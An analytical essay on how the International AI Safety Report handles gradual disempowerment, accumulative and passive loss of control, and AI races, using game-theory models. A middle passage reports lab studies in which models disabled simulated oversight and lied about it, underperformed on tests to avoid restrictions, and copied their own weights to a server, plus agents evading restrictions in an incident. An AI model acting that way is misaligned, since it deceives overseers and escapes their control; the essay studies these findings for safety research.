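Economies, cultures and states serve ordinary people fairly well, if unevenly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that two things keep them doing so. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking or taking their money elsewhere. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

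Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People earn money by doing work that others find useful, and their spending gives firms a reason to make what they want. If AI does most work more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the money, and firms have less reason to serve them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the harder tasks as well. People may also stop training for jobs that look likely to disappear, which would speed up the change.

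The paper's account of culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and a harmful ideology can spread widely, but one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can produce, select and pass on material themselves. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

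States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers has historically pushed governments to fund schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, so even a dictator can't antagonise them too much. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with AI would need far fewer people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and so can give their citizens less attention.

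Using one of these domains to fix another may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the state will depend on it, which gives the state leverage over them. If the government also protects people from AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what they read. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades.

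Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even get richer while deciding less and less. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and could end in human extinction.

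The early steps of the argument are the most secure. Institutions clearly depend on human work, and AI is clearly taking over some of it. Economists disagree about whether AI will take over nearly all of it. The argument depends most on the next step, that institutions will serve people less once they need them less. This may not follow, because deliberate controls such as elections might survive even if institutions no longer depend on human work. The claim that the loss would be permanent also assumes that people could not win their influence back later.

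### Accumulative risk and passive loss of control

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a related "accumulative" hypothesis, that smaller harms can weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a fairly modest shock sets off a collapse from which humanity can't recover. This differs from the usual view that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, which the philosopher Toby Ord even makes part of his definition.

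The harms Kasirzadeh lists include manipulation, misinformation, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance and the energy use of AI training. Bengio and colleagues dropped several of these subjects in 2026, so anyone who accepts Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has a reason to restore them. But Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, so nobody can use the hypothesis to tell how close a society is to one.

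Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without a shock or a collapse. In their milder outcome, GDP grows and public services improve while people lose their say. The table compares both ideas with the two kinds of loss of control that the International AI Safety Report distinguishes.

| Idea | How people lose control | Must an AI system resist people? | Where it ends |
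|---|---|---|---|
| Active loss of control | AI systems evade or disable oversight | Yes | Systems operate outside anyone's control |
| Passive loss of control | People hand over decisions and stop checking them | No | Meaningful oversight is impractical or impossible |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions need human work and consent less and less | No | People lose influence for good, perhaps amid prosperity |
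| Accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken institutions | No | A shock causes an unrecoverable collapse |

Passive loss of control and gradual disempowerment overlap a lot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "erosion of control" through many small decisions that each look sensible because they save time or money. But passive loss of control is about who makes decisions, while gradual disempowerment is also about whose interests those decisions serve.

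### From a paragraph to a footnote

The January 2025 edition described passive loss of control in one paragraph and a diagram. In this scenario, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing them, either because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow, or because people trust the systems. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The rest of the section covered active loss of control, which the report said had received more attention from researchers.

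In 2026 Bengio and colleagues moved the passive form to a footnote, where they explain that the loss-of-control section covers only active scenarios and that scenarios similar to the passive ones "are partly discussed" under human autonomy.

The section that pointer leads to is about individuals, and most of its evidence is about their competence to understand, plan and decide for themselves. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. In an experiment with 2,784 people labelling data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot shifted their opinions towards those it suggested.

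The section also covers emotional dependence. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. Some studies of AI companions link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce it.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the effects on society as a whole only in their passage on evidence gaps. They cite Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* for the argument that people with weaker decision-making skills may be less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, which could erode institutional accountability. Citing Kasirzadeh, they add that losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They call both possibilities "highly speculative".

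The report narrows the arguments of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh to fit a section on individuals. Its summary of Kulveit and colleagues is misleading, because their argument doesn't depend on anyone losing skills. Even a population of excellent decision-makers could lose its influence if employers no longer needed its work and the state no longer needed its taxes. The summary of Kasirzadeh is closer, but it starts from damage to individual autonomy, which is only one of many harms that could accumulate.

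The writers can't have been unaware of the fuller versions, since Douglas, Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh were all in the writing group.

Other parts of the argument appear elsewhere in the 2026 edition. According to the labour section, AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital, but the section doesn't cover how that would affect workers' political influence. Even the section on active loss of control draws on a gradual scenario. The works it cites for the view that human extinction is plausible include a taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, one of the risks in that taxonomy is a gradual handover of control to AI, driven by competition between institutions.

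### Two standards of evidence

Active loss of control has its own eight-page section, although nobody has observed a case as severe as the ones described there. Bengio and colleagues write that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the behaviour of today's systems would lead to a loss of control. In their introduction, they accept theoretical analysis and modelling as evidence for future risks. So reliance on theory can't explain why the report leaves out gradual disempowerment.

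An obvious defence is that there is also laboratory evidence for active loss of control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers gave one model files presented as its own code and weights, and it copied them to a new server.

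Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assessed the strength of the evidence from such experiments. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it was designed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory.

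Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They rated it "speculative" for autonomous replication, because the two available studies conflicted, and "weakly implausible" for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability. No study did well on whether its results would hold in real use. The review covered only systems released up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues think their sample probably over-represents striking positive results.

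So the defence is only partly successful. The experiments show that models can produce some of the relevant behaviours in artificial settings, but not that a system could combine them and escape control for good. The defence has become stronger since February 2026, because in the OpenAI incident that prompted the UN Panel's first brief, agents got around restrictions outside an experiment of this kind.

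Gradual disempowerment also has some experimental support, since the studies of automation bias show people deferring to AI. But they don't show that institutions neglect people they no longer need. The evidence for that comes from history, where causes are hard to separate. The evidence for active loss of control is therefore better, which is a fair reason to give it more pages but a weak reason to leave gradual disempowerment without a section, given that Bengio and colleagues say their work is most useful where understanding is most limited.

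Uuk and colleagues warn regulators against using the same evidence threshold for every kind of risk, because risks with complicated causes will look less well supported even when they are just as dangerous. They were defending attention to active loss of control, and their study left out the passive form, but their argument applies even more to slow social change, which no laboratory can reproduce. Taken too far, the argument would excuse any sufficiently complicated hypothesis. It would be reasonable to ask supporters of a hypothesis to say, at a minimum, what observation would count against it. Gradual disempowerment is weak by this standard, because its supporters can interpret prosperity as relative disempowerment and poverty as absolute disempowerment.

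### Objections and replies

Published objections to the hypothesis are mostly brief. The most direct is in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, which points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax AI and direct the money to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may continue but matter less, because politicians come to rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws.

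Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the hypothesis. In many democracies they do little paid work but receive large public transfers, and politicians court them because they vote. However, younger workers pay for those pensions and expect to receive their own later, and human officials run the system. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population whose work was no longer needed.

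The comparison with rentier states is also not clear-cut. *Position*, a 2026 paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their citizens have little say in government. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, although it had strong institutions before it found oil and still taxes its workers. The comparison suggests that existing democracies might cope better than new ones, but all these states still need human officials and soldiers.

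People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough in a period of fast growth. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable and lost power to other humans, so their history is evidence for the milder outcome but little evidence for the worse one. Most people also own far less than an aristocrat did.

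Another objection is that delegation is normal. Patients rely on surgeons and shareholders rely on managers without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this and argues that people can hand over a great deal as long as they keep practical ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. The danger arises only when they lose those ways for good. This distinction is useful because it helps a government decide what to protect. A ministry that lets AI process benefit claims is in little danger if it can still switch suppliers or bring back human staff, but it is in more danger once nobody on the staff understands the rules.

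Kulveit and colleagues write that no one, including them, has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic processes, but expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since a country that adopts them may fall behind others. A sceptic could take the lack of a plan as a sign that the problem is too vague to work on, but it could equally be a reason to start measuring the problem.

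### Attempts at measurement

Kulveit and colleagues proposed indicators for each domain. For the economy, they suggested labour's and AI's separate shares of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they suggested the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation, a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also wanted researchers to track how losses in one domain affect the others, because these interactions are the core of the hypothesis, though they are also the hardest part to measure.

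Researchers have made more progress with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses a large set of real conversations with AI assistants for signs of "situational disempowerment", such as inaccurate beliefs about reality. In some conversations, the assistant wrote a complete script for a personal decision that depended on the user's values, and the user appeared to follow it word for word. In others, users treated the assistant as an authority figure. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, for unclear reasons. People who give feedback may differ from other users, so this trend may not hold for everyone.

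*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical index for one person who relies on an AI adviser:

Disempowerment = (value the person could attain alone) − (value the person can expect with the adviser)

The person's original goals determine both values. Suppose someone could attain 10 points alone but can expect only 7 after coming to depend on the adviser. The index is then 10 − 7 = 3. If good advice raises the expected value to 12, the index is −2, and the person is better off. The index leaves out cases in which the adviser gradually changes what the person wants. This omission is serious for anyone interested in culture, where much of the worry is that people's goals will change.

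*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals and combines individual scores into a measure for a whole population. But it doesn't examine people's ability to affect what others can attain, so it misses most of what voters, unions and lobbyists do. A population could score well because everyone has many pleasant options, even if nobody in it could change a law.

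These papers all appeared after the December 2025 cut-off for the 2026 edition, but they don't overturn its statement that researchers lack methods for measuring effects on society as a whole. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes a similar view of military AI. It says that gradual loss of influence still needs a formal definition in that setting, and that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It suggests studying the same institutions over time, which would also suit civilian institutions.

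Labour's share of income has been tracked for a long time, and the US figure of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite gives a baseline. But even a sharp fall wouldn't establish whether gradual disempowerment has begun. Trade, weaker unions and higher profits can all reduce labour's share without AI. The rest of the income still goes mostly to human owners, so a falling share may show a shift of power between people rather than away from them. A recovery wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Labour's share also doesn't measure whether governments still respond to their citizens. It would be more informative to check whether governments have become less responsive to voters in places where labour's share has fallen a lot than in places where it hasn't.

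## Races between companies and between states

Three kinds of competition can push companies and governments into relying on AI, and people call each of them an "AI arms race". Companies may cut safety work to release their models sooner. States may compete for leadership in AI, meaning the best models, chips and researchers. Armed forces may compete to build AI weapons or to use AI in planning and command. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two companies can race each other while their government takes no interest.

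### How each edition treats them

Every edition of the International AI Safety Report discusses races between companies and, more briefly, between states.

| Kind of race | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cutting safety work | Cross-cutting societal risk factor | Societal challenge for risk management | Market failure, in section 3.1 |
| States competing for AI leadership | Countries may attract companies with lax rules | Governments may do less to reduce risks | Countries may avoid safety measures that slow their developers |
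| Military competition | No section | No section; autonomous weapons out of scope | No section |

In the interim report, Bengio wrote that risk factors "are distinct from risks" because they are conditions that make risks more likely or more harmful. He worried that states would compete for investment, as countries sometimes do by weakening labour law. By 2026 the concern was that states would fear falling behind a rival. Bengio and colleagues write that governments increasingly see AI as strategically important and may hesitate over safety measures if they think other countries aren't adopting similar ones.

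The January 2025 edition has the fullest explanation of races between companies. A leading model costs a great deal to train but little to serve to each additional user. The edition cites estimates of $40 million to train GPT-4 and a few cents to answer a query. The leader can therefore capture a large market quickly, while the runner-up may struggle to recover its costs. The 2026 edition projects that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate.

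The 2025 edition excludes lethal autonomous weapons because such topics are "covered in other fora", which it doesn't name. It mentions these weapons as an example of narrow AI (systems built for one task), which the whole report excludes. But the exclusion of narrow AI doesn't apply to a general-purpose model that officers use to plan operations or analyse intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir supplies language models to armed forces worldwide. Since the UN Panel can't cover military AI, this use could easily go unassessed. However, Bengio said the scope of future editions was still undecided.

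### Why a careful company might cut tests

Companies can end up cutting safety work even if they all understand the danger. Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release rival models in a market worth 12 points. If both test fully, or both cut their tests, they split the market equally. If only one cuts its tests, it releases first and takes 10 points, leaving 2 for the other. Each company that cuts its tests also lowers both companies' expected results by 2 points, because an accident would damage public trust in AI generally. In the table, A's result comes first.

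| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A cuts tests** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 8 points by cutting its tests and 6 by testing fully. If B cuts its tests, A gets 2 points by cutting its own and 0 by testing fully. A therefore does better by cutting its tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2 points, when each could have had 6 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

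A fine of 3 points for cutting tests would solve the problem. Cutting would then give A 5 points if its rival tests and −1 if its rival also cuts, so testing would be better in both cases. But the fine has to apply to both companies, which is difficult when they are in different countries. The example also leaves out the harm to everyone else. That harm gives the companies no reason to test unless the law makes them pay for it.

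### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) extended this reasoning to any number of developers in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their model makes these assumptions:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
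- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. If *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

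In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

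*s* = *µ*/(*en*), and probability of disaster = 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. The table uses the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper with *µ* = 1.

| Situation | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, each team knows its own capability or everyone's | 67% | 83% |
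| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. The main exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capabilities. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The surprising result is that a disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leading team that sees a rival close behind. Because the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, it isn't an argument against asking AI companies to tell outsiders how they test their models.

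The percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on the numbers chosen for the example. The model also assumes that there is a single race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release new AI models every few months, so a company that loses one round can catch up in the next, and customers can abandon a careless one. Bengio similarly wrote in 2025 that damage to trust and reputation might give companies stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

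### Whether a race is a risk or a cause of risks

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race makes teams less careful, but the harm comes from the AI system that the winner builds. This fits the International AI Safety Report's treatment of competition as a cause of other risks. If a race only makes cyberattacks or loss of control more likely, listing it as a separate risk would count the same harm twice. This argument is convincing for races in which companies cut safety tests.

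War between states is a harder case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China would carry three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They describe several routes to war. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Software is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might overrate their chances. A state might also attack because it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon.

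If a state attacked for that last reason, the war could start before anyone had built the system it feared. Competition would then have caused the harm without any AI system failing or anyone misusing one.

War is still the harm and the race still its cause, but the report has no section on war, so listing the race as a risk wouldn't count the same harm twice. The 2025 edition's list of risks also included a cause, market concentration, which does most of its harm by making other problems worse. The distinction between risks and risk factors therefore justifies the placement of races between companies, but it doesn't explain why the report leaves out war.

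Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extremely dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. AI might also help states monitor arms agreements and avoid misjudging each other. War is therefore a speculative harm, but the report covers other uncertain and potentially severe risks.

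*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the AI race its own section, divided into military and corporate races, even though it too describes racing as making dangerous outcomes more likely. The International AI Safety Report could also add a section on races without deciding whether a race is a risk or a cause of risk.

### Whether competition has reduced safety work

In January 2025 Bengio wrote that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. He relied on economic theory and examples from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety.

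Competition clearly didn't stop all safety work at AI companies in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. Several also added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But these facts don't show how much more the companies would have done without rivals, and there is little evidence on how well such voluntary measures work over time.

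The evidence is clearer that people use competition as an argument against safety rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. A year earlier, opponents of a Californian bill that required safety testing had warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Some of these people might have opposed the rules anyway, so their arguments don't prove that competition caused their opposition.

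AI companies also say that competition limits what they can do. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but claim to be locked in a race. He rejected this position, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices. He told the Council that the companies can slow down, as they had said they would if they could.

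The payoff example suggests that both sides are partly right. Each company can choose to test fully, but it loses 2 points if it does so alone. Bengio seems to accept this, because he added that "we shouldn't count on" companies slowing down. He called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, which could work like the fine in the example. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training or deploying it.

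The speech names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The race isn't one of them, which is consistent with treating it as a cause. But Bengio also said that the race "threatens every nation", so he evidently thinks it deserves governments' attention however it is classified.

### Chip controls and the aims of states

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but this policy isn't clear evidence that the two countries are racing. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer attributes them partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, would gain irreversible dominance.

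The Trump administration's 2025 action plan also aims for global dominance in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says this approach treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Yet the administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, a highly capable AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

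Another explanation is that the two administrations were trying to win different things. Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to China is a way to compete for market share, but it helps a rival if the goal is to reach AGI first. A race for market share also carries less risk of war, since a state has little reason to attack a rival for gaining customers.

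China's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, its main national AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to spend on it than their American competitors.

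### Whether talk of a race can start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the US–China race to AGI is largely a fiction, and a dangerous one. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that the real race is between American companies, which cite the threat of Chinese AGI to avoid regulation. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

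The concern about race language is older than the current policies. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* had already distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race.

A false story can start a race only if each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each of two states gets 6 points if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 0 if it holds back while the other races, and 2 if both race. Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to the other racing. Holding back then earns it an average of 6 − 6*p* points and racing earns 5 − 3*p*, so racing is better when *p* is above one third. A false story that raises *p* from 20% to 50% on both sides would start a race that neither wanted.

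In the earlier example about companies, the story would make no difference, because each company did better by cutting tests, whatever its rival did. Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry is therefore most serious if states would be content to hold back together. His optimism about cooperation with China suggests he thinks they might be.

The evidence that race language has this effect is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the American action plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant at a meeting say that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things harder for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who was in the writing group for all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".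 The 2026 edition recognises that governments act on what they believe about other countries, but its passage on competition between states doesn't discuss whether those beliefs are accurate.

One reply is that a story can be true even if the people who tell it profit from it. Transformer accepts that some of these people have legitimate concerns. Published plans may also differ from what a government does in secret, and China could change course. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't obviously seem to be racing, "at any rate in public".

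Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different argument in 2024, that the United States should compete hard because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend more time on safety. This could be a reason to race even if China isn't racing yet. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the argument some support. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead means a safer winner.

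But a lead only helps if the country that has it chooses to use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also point out that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Others they cite argue that spies could quickly erase any lead, leaving two closely matched rivals, which is one of the most dangerous situations in the model.
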